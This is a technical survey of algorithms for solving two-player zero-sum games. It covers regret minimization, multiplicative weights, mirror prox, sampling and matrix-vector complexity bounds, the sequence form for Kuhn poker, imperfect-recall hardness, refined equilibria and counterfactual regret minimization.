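The equation also gives another proof of the minimax theorem. Row's best guarantee is at least what x̄ guarantees, and Column's best cap is at most what ȳ enforces, so the two values differ by at most the gap. If both players use a method whose regret grows more slowly than T against every opponent, the gap shrinks to zero as T grows, so the two values are equal. Regret minimization on game trees, the basis of the strongest poker programs, relies on the same argument.

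### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is such a method. It replaces the best response of fictitious play with a soft one, in which the player chooses action i with probability proportional to exp(ηSᵢ). Here Sᵢ is the total payoff that action i would have earned so far, and η is a small positive learning rate. An action that has done slightly worse than the best one is only slightly less likely to be chosen.

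The regret bound takes a few lines. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let W be the sum of exp(ηSᵢ) over the n actions, so W starts at n. A round in which action i pays gᵢ and the player uses probabilities p multiplies W by Σ pᵢ exp(ηgᵢ). By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most exp(η·Σ pᵢgᵢ + η²/8), and Σ pᵢgᵢ is exactly the player's expected payoff in that round. After T rounds, then,

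ln W ≤ ln n + η · (total payoff received) + η²T/8

W is also at least exp(η · max Sᵢ), the term of the best action. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8

The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln n / T), where it equals √(T ln n / 2). If both players have n actions, their regrets add up to at most √(2T ln n), so the gap of the average strategies is at most √(2 ln n / T).

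With 100 actions and ε = 0.01, this requires T = 2 · ln 100 / 0.0001, or about 92,000 rounds, and η = 0.02. Linear programming would solve a game of that size exactly with less work. Multiplicative weights has the advantage in very large games because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so a million actions take three times as many rounds as a hundred. However, reducing ε to 0.001 with 100 actions raises the number of rounds to 9.2 million.

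### From 1/ε² rounds to 1/ε

Two methods from the early 2000s reduced the number of rounds from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, ignoring logarithms. Yurii Nesterov's method starts from Row's problem, which is to maximize the smallest entry of xᵀA. That minimum has kinks where the smallest entry changes from one column to another, and kinks slow down methods that follow gradients. Nesterov replaced it with a smooth function:

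−μ · ln Σⱼ exp(−(xᵀA)ⱼ/μ)

This differs from the true minimum by at most μ ln n. Its gradient is Ay, where y is Column's multiplicative-weights response to x, so smoothing gives Column a soft best response. Kornowski and Shamir (2024) summarize the step count in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which uses momentum from earlier steps, needs about √(L/ε) steps, where L limits how fast the gradient changes. Here L is about 1/μ, so choosing μ = ε/ln n makes the smoothing error at most ε and the number of steps about √(ln n)/ε, up to another logarithmic factor.

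Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror prox is an extragradient method. Such methods address a difficulty that ordinary minimization does not have. When two players each follow their own gradient, they can spiral away from the equilibrium. For example, in the game with payoff x·y, Row chooses any number x to raise the payoff, Column chooses any number y to lower it, and the equilibrium is (0, 0). If both take a step of size η along their own gradients, (x, y) moves to (x + ηy, y − ηx), which multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η².

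In an extragradient method, the players take that step only as a trial. They compute the payoffs at the trial point, then use them to take the real step from the original point. The new point is ((1 − η²)x + ηy, (1 − η²)y − ηx), and the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 when η is between 0 and 1. Mirror prox does the same with multiplicative-weights updates instead of straight steps. It uses two pairs of matrix-vector products per round, and the gap of its average strategies falls like 1/T.

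Optimistic methods avoid the second pair by using the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's. In optimistic Hedge, this means counting the most recent payoffs twice in the score. Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*, describe the kind of regret bound behind this approach. Up to constants, it has the form

regret ≤ (ln n)/η + η · Σ (change in payoffs)² − (1/η) · Σ (change in own strategy)²

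Row's payoffs change only when Column's strategy changes, and by no more than that strategy does. If the constant η is small enough, the negative term in Column's bound therefore cancels the positive term in Row's, and vice versa. The sum of the regrets is then at most of order ln(mn) for any number of rounds T, so the gap is at most of order ln(mn)/T.

Choosing η this way requires knowing the scale of the payoffs. Tsuchiya and colleagues removed this requirement by adjusting the learning rate to the changes seen so far, and still obtained a 1/T rate.

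Methods that output the average of low-regret play cannot do better than 1/T. Tsuchiya (2026) proved in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* that for any deterministic pair of learning algorithms, some n-by-n game forces total regret of order log n, the same order that optimistic Hedge achieves. The proof builds the payoff matrix while the algorithms run, adding a piece after each round without changing the payoffs already reported. One hidden row always has payoff 0, while every strategy Row has played loses 1/3 against one hidden column. Each round can rule out about half of the candidates for the hidden row and column, so the construction lasts about log₂ n rounds and adds at least 1/3 to the total regret in each.

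### Reading only part of the matrix

Running time also depends on the work per round, and each matrix-vector product in a dense n-by-n game takes n² operations. In 1995 Michael Grigoriadis and Leonid Khachiyan avoided these products by sampling. Their algorithm estimates Ay by drawing a column j with probability yⱼ and using that column's payoffs. The estimate is correct on average and takes only one look-up per row. The algorithm resembles fictitious play, except that each player draws actions from a soft best response to the opponent's past draws.

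The total time is (m + n)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. When n is well above 1/ε², this is less than the time it takes to read the matrix once.

*Variance Reduction for Matrix Games* (Carmon, Jin and colleagues, 2019) combined sampling with occasional exact matrix-vector products. The algorithm computes Ay₀ exactly at a reference strategy y₀, then estimates only the difference A(y − y₀). It samples column j with probability proportional to |yⱼ − y₀ⱼ|, so the noise is proportional to the distance between y and y₀. When y has moved too far from y₀, the algorithm computes a new reference. For a dense n-by-n game, it takes time of about n² + n^1.5/ε.

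For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, ignoring logarithms and constants, mirror prox takes about 10¹¹ operations, pure sampling 10¹⁰, and variance reduction 10⁹. Pure sampling takes the fewest operations of the three when ε is above about 1/√n, here 0.01. Carmon and colleagues estimate that interior-point methods take about n^ω operations, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. With the best exponent known in 2019, about 2.37, these methods are in theory faster than variance reduction when ε is below about n^(−0.87), here 0.0003. With ω = 9/4, the threshold rises to n^(−3/4), here 0.001. *Coordinate Methods for Matrix Games* (2020) gives a method that samples single payoffs instead of whole rows and columns, which helps when most payoffs in each row and column are close to zero.

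### Fewer than 1/ε matrix-vector products

For about twenty years, every known method needed at least about 1/ε products. Limits in more general settings suggested that no faster method existed. The error of low-regret play cannot shrink faster than 1/T. Minimizing a general function as smooth as Nesterov's takes about 1/ε gradients, and so does solving the broader class of equilibrium problems for which Nemirovski designed his method. In a matrix game, however, the payoffs are linear in each strategy, so every product gives information about the same fixed matrix, which an algorithm can store and reuse.

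Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*, used this to reach about ε^(−8/9) products. Their algorithm takes extragradient steps 1/τ times longer than the safe length, where τ < 1, and checks each one. If a step passes, it makes 1/τ times the normal progress. If it fails, the failure identifies one direction for each player along which the matrix has a component of size at least τ. The algorithm subtracts this component from the unknown matrix and stores it in an explicit model, which later steps can use without further products. In suitable units, the squared entries of the matrix sum to at most 1, and each failure removes at least τ² from that sum, so there can be at most 1/τ² failures.

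These units suit ordinary Euclidean distance, but multiplicative-weights steps measure changes in probabilities by ratios. The algorithm therefore solves a series of easier games, each with a penalty of strength α for moving away from the previous solution. If α is large enough to keep every probability within a constant factor of its old value, ratios behave like rescaled distances. Each easier game takes about τ/α successful steps and at most 1/τ² failed steps. Choosing τ = α^(1/3) makes these two bounds about equal, for a total of about α^(−2/3) products per game.

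A weaker penalty reduces the number of easier games the method must solve but makes each one harder. If α never falls below β, the method needs about β/ε + ε^(−2/3) easier games. With β = ε^(1/3), it needs about ε^(−2/3) games of at most ε^(−2/9) products each, for a total of at most about ε^(−8/9) products.

This algorithm starts a new model of the matrix for every easier game. *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (2026), by the same three researchers, keeps the old models. The rescaling changes with the current strategies, so an old model describes a slightly outdated matrix. The new algorithm therefore stores models of the differences between the rescaled matrices at earlier points, arranged so that a logarithmic number of them add up to the current model. It also changes the outer loop to limit how far the strategies move in total. On average, each easier game then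 needs only a logarithmic number of products, and the total falls to about ε^(−2/3).

| Method | Products, ignoring logarithms | At ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 1/ε² | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Smoothing, mirror prox, optimistic Hedge | 1/ε | 1,000,000 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025 | ε^(−8/9) | about 215,000 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2026 | ε^(−2/3) | 10,000 |

Kornowski and Shamir proved that, in large games, no deterministic algorithm can improve on the last row by more than logarithmic factors. Their proof again builds the matrix in response to the algorithm's queries. This technique does not cover randomized algorithms, because the matrix must then be fixed before the algorithm draws its random numbers.

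In October 2026, Wu and Fang closed this gap in *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games*, starting from a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. After any sequence of queries, the part of the matrix they have not revealed is still random, so the algorithm cannot reliably estimate the smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to being non-invertible. A faster game solver would also solve linear systems faster, and repeated solving would reveal that value. Colombo, an automated research system at Peking University powered by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, did nearly all of the research.

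The hard games used to prove the lower bound have about ε^(−2/3) actions per player. The bound cannot hold for much smaller games, because n matrix-vector products are enough to read an n-column matrix one column at a time. The results also count only these products. Karmarkar and colleagues point out that their algorithm does not immediately improve running time, because maintaining and using the model also takes computation.

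### The average strategy and the last one

The regret theorem concerns the players' average strategies, and their final strategies may be far from equilibrium. After 900 rounds of fictitious play in rock–paper–scissors, the average strategies have a gap of 0.044, but in each round the two players choose the same pure action as each other, and such a pair has a gap of 2, the largest possible. James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that under multiplicative weights, if the equilibrium gives every action positive probability, the current strategies drift away from it towards the boundary, as in the outward spiral of the toy game.

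In a matrix game, a programmer can easily compute the average strategy by keeping a running sum of the strategies and dividing by T, the number of rounds. This is harder when a neural network represents the strategy, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. The programmer must store many past networks or train another one to imitate their mixture. The difference between average and current strategies also matters if the players are people or firms that learn as they go, because they actually play the current strategies. An opponent who recognized fictitious play during a long run of scissors could win every round with rock until the run ended.

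Convergence of the current strategies is a stronger property than convergence of the averages. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) notes that the gap is a convex function of the two strategies, so the gap of the averages is at most the average of the gaps in the individual rounds. Therefore, if the gap of the current strategies goes to zero, so does the gap of the averages. In rock–paper–scissors, the gap of the averages can go to zero while the gap of the current strategies does not.

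With extragradient and optimistic methods, the current strategies can themselves converge, because the steps turn the spiral inwards. Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved in 2018 that this happens for optimistic multiplicative weights if the equilibrium is unique and the learning rate is small enough, though convergence can be slow. For extragradient and optimistic methods with ordinary gradient steps, Yang Cai, Argyris Oikonomou and Weiqiang Zheng proved in 2022 that the gap of the current strategies falls like 1/√T, compared with 1/T for the averages. In 2024 Cai, Zheng and colleagues showed that optimistic multiplicative weights has no comparable guarantee. For any number of rounds, there is a 2-by-2 game in which its current strategies are still far from equilibrium. The method adds up all past payoffs, so after a long run in favour of one action it takes a long time to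 change course.

Another remedy is to add the kind of penalty that Karmarkar and colleagues use. With a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, a game has a single equilibrium, and the current strategies of simple methods converge to it. Moving the reference to that equilibrium and repeating the process leads to an equilibrium of the original game.

Guarantees for the current strategies are also possible when the players do not know the payoffs. Abe and colleagues studied a learner who controls both players and sees only a noisy payoff for the one cell played in each round. Before each play, the learner draws a payoff matrix at random from its current beliefs and finds an equilibrium of that matrix. It plays that equilibrium, then updates its belief about the observed cell. If the true game has a unique equilibrium, the gaps of the strategies played over T rounds add up to about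 √T in expectation, or about log T if that equilibrium is pure. The total is smaller for a pure equilibrium because small errors in the estimated payoffs usually leave it unchanged, while they shift the probabilities of a mixed one.

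## Game trees and the sequence form, 1953 to 1996

The methods described so far all start from a payoff matrix. A game with many moves can also be written as a matrix, with a row for every complete plan, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Harold Kuhn's three-card poker of 1950 is small enough to demonstrate both the problem and a solution by hand.

Two players each put $1 into the pot and receive one card from a deck of an ace, a king and a queen. The first player checks or bets $1. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player can also check or can bet $1, and if the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. A player who folds gives up the pot. If neither player folds, the player with the higher card wins it.

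Each player has six information sets, one for each combination of three possible cards and two decision points. The first player decides when opening and again after checking and facing a bet, while the second player decides after a check or after a bet. With two actions at each information set, a player has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, so the matrix has 4,096 entries. The tree has only 30 leaves, five for each of the six deals. With 13 different cards, the tree would have 780 leaves and each player would have 67,108,864 pure strategies.

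Some of these plans are duplicates, because a first player who opens with a bet on the ace never has to decide whether to call with it after checking. Merging duplicates leaves the first player with 27 plans, but the second player still has 64, and the number of plans still grows exponentially with the size of the game. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman compared this smaller matrix with the sequence form in *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, and only the sequence form remained tractable for larger games.

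### Weights on sequences

A sequence is the series of actions a player has taken on the way to some node. In Kuhn poker, the first player has four sequences for each of the three cards: bet, check, check then fold, and check then call. With the empty sequence, that makes 13, and the second player also has 13. A player with perfect recall has one sequence for every action at every information set, plus the empty one, so the number of sequences grows only linearly with the size of the tree.

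The sequence form describes a strategy by giving each sequence σ a realization weight x(σ), the probability that the player chooses all the actions in σ if the other player and chance allow it. The weights obey simple rules. None is negative, the empty sequence has weight 1, and at every information set the weight that flows in equals the weight that flows out. If the first player holds the king, for example:

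x(bet) + x(check) = 1

x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check)

Any numbers that satisfy these rules describe a strategy. To play it, the player finds the probability of each action by division. For example, the probability of calling after a check and a bet is x(check, call)/x(check).

With sequence weights, the expected payoff is linear in each player's strategy. If strategies are written as action probabilities, the chance of reaching a leaf is a product with one factor per move, and long products of unknowns are hard to optimize. With sequence weights, it is the probability of the chance moves times one weight x(σ) for the first player and one weight y(τ) for the second. Adding up the payoffs at all leaves, weighted by these probabilities, gives an expected payoff of xᵀAy, as in a matrix game. The entry of A for a pair of sequences is the sum of the payoffs at the leaves where that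 pair ends, each multiplied by its chance probability. In Kuhn poker, A has 13 rows and 13 columns, and only 30 of its 169 entries are nonzero.

Finding the best x is again a linear program. Suppose the second player responds as well as possible to x, and let v(h) be the first player's resulting payoff from information set h of the second player, counting each outcome with its chance probability and the weight x. The second player picks the action that makes v(h) smallest, which gives one constraint for every action a at h:

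v(h) ≤ (payoff at leaves where a is the second player's last action) + (sum of v(h′) over the second player's next information sets h′ after a)

The program maximizes the payoff at the start of the game subject to these constraints and the rules for x. For Kuhn poker it has 19 variables (13 weights and six values v(h)), whereas the program for the full matrix has 65.

In one strategy that the program could return, the first player always checks. If the second player then bets, the first player folds the queen, calls with the king one time in three and always calls with the ace. The entries below are the first player's payoffs for each of the second player's replies to the check, multiplied by the 1/6 probability of each deal.

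| Second player's card | Second player checks | Second player bets | Worse for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| King | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Ace | −1/3 | −7/18 | −7/18 |

The last column adds up to −1/18, so this strategy loses at most 1/18 of a dollar per hand on average. The second player can enforce that loss with the following strategy. After a check, the second player bets with the ace, checks with the king and bluffs with the queen one time in three. After a bet, the second player calls with the ace, calls with the king one time in three and folds the queen. The same kind of calculation shows that the first player can't average more than −1/18 against this strategy, so the value of Kuhn poker to the first player is −1/18.

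The Soviet mathematician I. V. Romanovskii described this construction in 1962, but few people outside the Soviet Union noticed. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel found it independently and published the linear program in 1994. Von Stengel (1996) developed it into a general description of games in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*. Miltersen and Sørensen report in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* that Billings and colleagues used it to solve simplified versions of two-player Texas Hold'em with about ten million positions each, and that Gilpin and Sandholm used it to solve the smaller poker game Rhode Island Hold'em. For still larger trees, regret minimization on the same weights later replaced linear programming. In theory, OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm of November 2026 also applies here.

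### What perfect recall contributes

The flow rule requires a single sequence to lead to each information set. Perfect recall guarantees this, because every node in an information set then follows the same sequence of the player's own moves. If two sequences could lead to the same information set, the rule would have no single weight to divide among the actions there.

The sequence form also gives a short proof of Kuhn's 1953 theorem that mixed and behavioral strategies are equivalent under perfect recall. Suppose a player draws a complete plan at random from a mixed strategy, and let the weight w(σ) be the probability that the plan includes every action in σ. A plan that includes the sequence leading to an information set includes exactly one action there, so these weights obey the flow rule. The player can therefore instead draw an action at each information set, with probability equal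 to the corresponding ratio of weights. This gives the same weights, and the player's strategy affects the leaf probabilities only through them.

The equivalence fails without perfect recall, as it did for the team in the matching game. If a player chooses a or b, forgets the choice, and then chooses c or d, a mixed strategy can split its probability between "a, c" and "b, d", but a behavioral strategy cannot because it draws the two actions independently. Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016) point out in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* that some zero-sum games with such a player have no equilibrium in behavioral strategies.

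Even when a best behavioral strategy exists, its probabilities may be irrational. In one of their examples, the opponent can limit the forgetful player's expected payoff to the smallest of three values, which are three times the probability of "a, c", three times the probability of "b, d", and the total probability of the other two combinations. If the player chooses a with probability p and c with probability q, the best guarantee requires q = 1 − p and 5p(1 − p) = 1. This gives p = (5 ± √5)/10, which is irrational even though all the payoffs are whole numbers. Koller and Megiddo had found the first example of this kind in 1992.

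### Koller and Megiddo's two results

The same 1992 paper, *The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form*, settled the complexity of both cases. For a player with perfect recall, Koller and Megiddo gave the first algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree. They already used weights for one player's strategy, but they had a constraint for each of the opponent's exponentially many pure strategies. The ellipsoid method can handle these constraints because it needs only one violated constraint at each step, which can be found by computing the opponent's best response. The 1994 program made the ellipsoid method unnecessary.

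They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player without perfect recall can guarantee a given payoff. The proof turns a logical formula into a game. The formula has m clauses, each with three different variables, such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses.

The opponent secretly picks a clause. The forgetful player then names a truth value for each of the clause's three variables, one after another, and wins 1 if at least one answer makes the clause true and 0 otherwise. All nodes where the player is asked about the same variable belong to one information set. The player therefore knows which variable the question is about, but not which clause the opponent picked or what the previous answers were.

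A pure strategy in this game is an assignment for the whole formula. If the formula is satisfiable, the player can follow a satisfying assignment and always win 1. If it is not, every assignment fails at least one clause, so an opponent who picks a clause at random holds any mixed strategy to at most 1 − 1/m. The player can therefore guarantee 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The tree has 8m leaves, so the translation takes polynomial time. A player who remembered the clause could easily satisfy it.

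The game becomes a team game if a different member answers for each variable. Each member decides at most once and so has nothing to forget, and the difficulty comes only from what the members cannot tell each other. The problem is hard even with two members and no adversary. Chance picks a clause and one of its variables. The first member sees the clause and names three truth values that satisfy it, the second sees only the variable and names a value for it, and the team wins if the two agree on that variable. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the team can always win. If it has none, the values the second member plans to name violate some clause. The first member's answer for that clause must differ from them on at least one variable, so the team loses with probability at least 1/(3m). Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall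 equilibrium computation* that the problem for a single forgetful player stays NP-hard even if the answer may be off by a fixed constant.

The problem stays hard even without chance moves. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, constructed a hard game with one player and no random moves. The player first makes 2k left-or-right choices without knowing how many have gone before. Each pair "left, right" counts as the bit 0 and "right, left" as the bit 1, and if any pair repeats the same move, the game ends with payoff 0. The k bits select one of m = 2ᵏ clauses. A player who goes left with probability p reaches each clause with probability (p(1 − p))ᵏ, which is at most 1/m², so the expected payoff is at most 1/m. It reaches 1/m only if the player's later answers satisfy every clause. The hardness applies only to behavioral strategies, because each pure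 strategy leads to a single leaf and a program can find the best one by checking the leaves in turn.

The harm from forgetting also depends on what the player forgets. Čermák and colleagues study players who forget only their own past actions, a property called A-loss recall. If such a player may draw a complete plan at random before play, the player can work out the forgotten actions from the plan. The available mixed strategies are then the same as with perfect recall, so the sequence form works. If the player must randomize separately at each information set, Čermák and colleagues prove that finding the best payoff the player can guarantee is NP-hard.

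In their reduction, the forgetful player picks a clause and the opponent tries to guess it. If the guess is wrong, the player's payoff is 0. If it is right, the player has to satisfy the clause without remembering it, for a payoff of m, the number of clauses. If the formula is satisfiable, the player can guarantee an expected payoff of 1 by picking clauses uniformly. Guaranteeing 1 against every guess requires picking each clause with probability at least 1/m, so every probability is exactly 1/m and every clause must be satisfied.

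Koller and Megiddo showed that when both players have imperfect recall, deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff with a pure strategy is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

### Refined equilibria

An equilibrium strategy from the sequence form guarantees the value of the game, but it may still prescribe bad moves after the opponent makes a mistake. The division that turns weights into probabilities is undefined at information sets with weight zero, and even where it is defined, the program does not require the strategy to earn more than the value. Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate this with the game Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles 52 cards, and the first player may either end the game or offer the second player $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. A standard solver returned an equilibrium in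 which the first player makes no offer and the second, if asked, guesses that the card is the ace of spades. This is still an equilibrium because the first player never makes the offer, so the bad guess does not affect the payoff.

A refinement is an extra condition that excludes some equilibria of this kind. David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium requires every player to act optimally at every information set, given beliefs that are consistent with the strategies. In Guess-the-Ace, the second player must therefore say "no". But sequential equilibrium does not require a player to exploit mistakes the opponent might make later. In a version of Kuhn poker that allows a raise, a solver's equilibrium has the first player check with the ace and then call when the second player bets. Raising could only help, but it earns no more than calling if the opponent would fold, so the equilibrium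 is still sequential. Reinhard Selten's normal-form perfect equilibrium excludes this equilibrium, because in two-player games it rules out every dominated strategy.

Miltersen and Sørensen found a polynomial-time algorithm for an equilibrium with both properties. They require every action to have at least a tiny probability ε, so that play can reach every information set that chance allows. They treat ε as a symbol smaller than any positive number, solve the modified linear program, and then let ε go to zero. The resulting strategies have sensible probabilities everywhere.

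Mistakes can also differ in how much a player loses by making them. In Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning, Bob hides a penny heads or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses which. Before she guesses, Bob may also give her a penny. He never should, and in one equilibrium Alice always guesses heads after a gift. If Bob hid the penny tails up, she then gets only the gift, whereas guessing at random would give her a penny and a half on average. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium excludes this by assuming that players make mistakes that lose them more far less often than mistakes that lose them less. Even if Bob gave the gift by mistake, Alice should still expect him to have hidden the penny well.

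Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) showed in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* how to compute a proper equilibrium by solving a series of linear programs. The first finds the value of the game and identifies which of the opponent's actions are mistakes. The next maximizes the opponent's smallest loss from any of these mistakes, and the process repeats with the mistakes that remain. Neither the size of each program nor the number of programs exceeds the size of the tree. The method also affects which optimal strategy is chosen in games without hidden information. Suppose a player can move "up" or "down" and both moves lead to a draw under correct play, but a mistake by the opponent would gain the player 1 after "up" and 2 after "down". The proper strategy chooses "up" with probability 2/3, so that either mistake gains the player 2/3 on average. In tic-tac-toe, where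 every opening also leads to a draw under correct play, the proper strategy starts in the middle square with probability 1/13.

Other polynomial-time algorithms followed in 2017 for extensive-form perfect equilibrium, in which players may slip at each information set separately. More came in 2021 for one-sided refinements, in which a perfect player faces a fallible one, and in 2023 for observable perfect equilibrium, which considers only mistakes that the other player can see. Farina (2023) reports practical algorithms that find exact trembling-hand refinements in games with up to half a billion leaves.

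In November 2026, Sam Ganzfried's *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* added the extensive-form version of proper equilibrium, which ranks actions separately at every information set, while Myerson's original condition ranks complete plans. Suppose a player can go Out and receive 1, or go In and then choose between Good, which pays 1, and Bad, which pays 0. If the player might later choose Bad by accident, In is worth slightly less than 1, so the extensive-form condition requires Out. Myerson's condition also allows In followed by Good, because that plan itself contains no mistake.

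To compute such an equilibrium, Ganzfried limits the probabilities at each information set. If there are three actions, their probabilities must be a mixture of the six orderings of 1, ε and ε², each divided by 1 + ε + ε². A best response within these limits plays any worse action at most ε times as often as a better one. An information set with m actions has m! orderings, but m² extra variables can describe their mixtures, so the linear program stays small.

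In the last step, the algorithm lets ε go to zero, which requires tracking the ratios between weights. In the In-or-Out example, the weight of In is ε/(1 + ε) and the weight of In followed by Good is ε/(1 + ε)². Both go to zero, but their ratio tends to 1, so the limiting strategy correctly chooses Good after In. The algorithm finds an ε below which the form of the solution no longer changes, writes every weight as a ratio of polynomials in ε, and computes the limits exactly. Ganzfried credits ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof. The algorithm is polynomial but not strongly polynomial, and the required ε is so small that an efficient implementation remains future work.

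## Counterfactual regret minimization and poker, from 2007

Two-player ("heads-up") limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has just under 10¹⁸ positions. Researchers had used sequence-form linear programs to solve poker games with about ten million positions. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues replaced the linear program with repeated play and solved a simplified hold'em game with 1.65 × 10¹² positions. They called their method counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), and most of the strongest poker programs since then have used some version of it.

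CFR puts a small learner at every information set, where it chooses only among the actions available there, instead of learning over complete plans. For each action, the program stores an accumulated regret and a running total for the average strategy.

### Counterfactual regret

Each learner needs a payoff for each of its actions. CFR uses the action's counterfactual value, which is a sum over the leaves that play can reach after the action. Each leaf contributes its payoff times the probability that chance and the opponent make all their moves on the path to it and that the player makes its own moves after the action. This product omits the probabilities of the player's earlier moves, so the value is what the player would earn at this information set if it had done everything it could to get there. A learner therefore keeps receiving useful payoffs even when the player's current strategy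 avoids its information set.

In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose the first player holds the king, has checked, and faces a bet. In the current round of training, the second player always bets after a check with the ace and bets half the time with the queen. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the ace has weight 1/6 and the queen 1/12. Folding loses $1 in both cases, so its counterfactual value is −1/4. Calling loses $2 to the ace and wins $2 from the queen, so its value is −1/3 + 1/6 = −1/6.

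The regret of an action in one round is its counterfactual value minus the average value of the learner's current mixture, and the learner adds up each action's regrets over the rounds. To choose its next mixture, it uses regret matching, a rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. Each action gets a probability proportional to its accumulated regret if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If no regret is positive, the learner gives every action the same probability.

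Suppose the accumulated regrets are 6/48 for folding and 2/48 for calling. The learner then folds with probability 3/4, and its mixture is worth −11/48. In this round, folding has regret −12/48 + 11/48 = −1/48, and calling has regret −8/48 + 11/48 = 3/48. Both totals become 5/48, so in the next round the learner folds half the time.

### Why local regrets control the total

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive local regrets:

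total regret ≤ Σ over information sets I of max(regret at I, 0)

The proof switches the player from the strategy used in a given round to a fixed alternative, one information set at a time, starting at the top of the tree. When the switch reaches I, the player already follows the alternative above I and still follows the old strategy below it. The change in payoff is therefore the difference between the two mixtures' counterfactual values at I, multiplied by the probability that the alternative makes the moves leading to I. That probability is the same in every round, so the total contribution of I over all rounds is at most the local regret times that probability, which is at most 1.

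The argument uses perfect recall, because the player's own moves leading to I must be the same at every node in I. Any method with low regret can replace regret matching as the local learner, as Farina explains in the lecture notes *Learning in extensive-form games*.

In the example, multiplying each action's old total by its new regret and adding gives 6 × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 0, in units of 1/48². The sum is always zero, because regret matching plays actions in proportion to their old positive totals, and a mixture has zero average regret against itself. The sum of the squared positive totals therefore grows in each round by at most the sum of the squared new regrets. With A actions and payoffs that span a range Δ, that is at most AΔ², so after T rounds no total exceeds Δ√(AT).

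Let N be the number of information sets of both players together. By the link between regret and equilibrium, the average strategies have a gap of at most

Δ · N · √A / √T

The average weights each round's strategy at an information set by the probability that the player's own actions lead there, so a round in which that probability is nine times as high counts nine times as much.

For Kuhn poker, Δ = 4, N = 12 and A = 2, so the bound guarantees a gap of at most $0.01 after about 46 million rounds. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, tightened the bound by grouping information sets that follow the same actions of the player, which reduces the number to about 11 million. Under the original bound, the number of rounds needed grows with the square of the number of information sets, but Zinkevich and colleagues found that it grew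 only linearly in their hold'em experiments.

### Sampling the tree

Plain CFR visits the whole game tree in every iteration. Zinkevich and colleagues avoided this in poker by dealing one random set of cards per iteration, so each iteration visited only 18,496 positions. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors.

Lanctot and colleagues generalized the idea to any game. Their program visits a random part of the tree and divides each payoff by the probability of visiting it, so that the estimated regrets are correct on average. In external sampling, the program tries all of the updating player's actions but draws a single action for the opponent and for chance. The counterfactual value is weighted by the same probabilities used for these draws, so they cancel and the program doesn't need to divide. If the two players make about equally many decisions, each round visits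 roughly the square root of the number of positions, while the number of rounds grows only by a constant factor. In outcome sampling, the program follows a single path from the root to a leaf.

In a version of the bidding card game Goofspiel with 98 million positions, both sampling methods brought the gap below 0.5 after visiting a few million nodes, while plain CFR needed 2.5 billion. In a version of tic-tac-toe that hides each move for one turn, however, outcome sampling did worse than plain CFR with pruning, which skips parts of the tree the opponent never plays to.

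### Faster learners

In regret matching, an action that does badly for a long time accumulates a large negative regret. If it loses 1 per round for 1,000 rounds and then becomes the best action by 1 per round, the learner does not play it for another 1,000 rounds. *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) introduced a variant that resets every negative total to zero after each round, so the learner returns to such an action immediately. CFR+ also updates the players in turn, each against the other's newest strategy, and gives later rounds more weight in the average. In one-card poker it needed less than a tenth as many rounds as plain CFR. Its regret tables also contain many exact zeros, which makes them easy to compress.

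CFR+ is slow to recover from large mistakes, because an early blunder also inflates the regret of the other actions. In *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) give the example of a learner choosing among three actions with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. After one round of playing each action with equal probability, the first two actions have regrets of about 333,333 and 333,334, and the learner needs 471,407 rounds before it plays only the second. Their linear CFR weights round t by t and needs only 970 rounds. The weights 1 + 2 + … + 970 add up to about 471,000, so these rounds offset the blunder about as much as 471,000 equally weighted rounds would.

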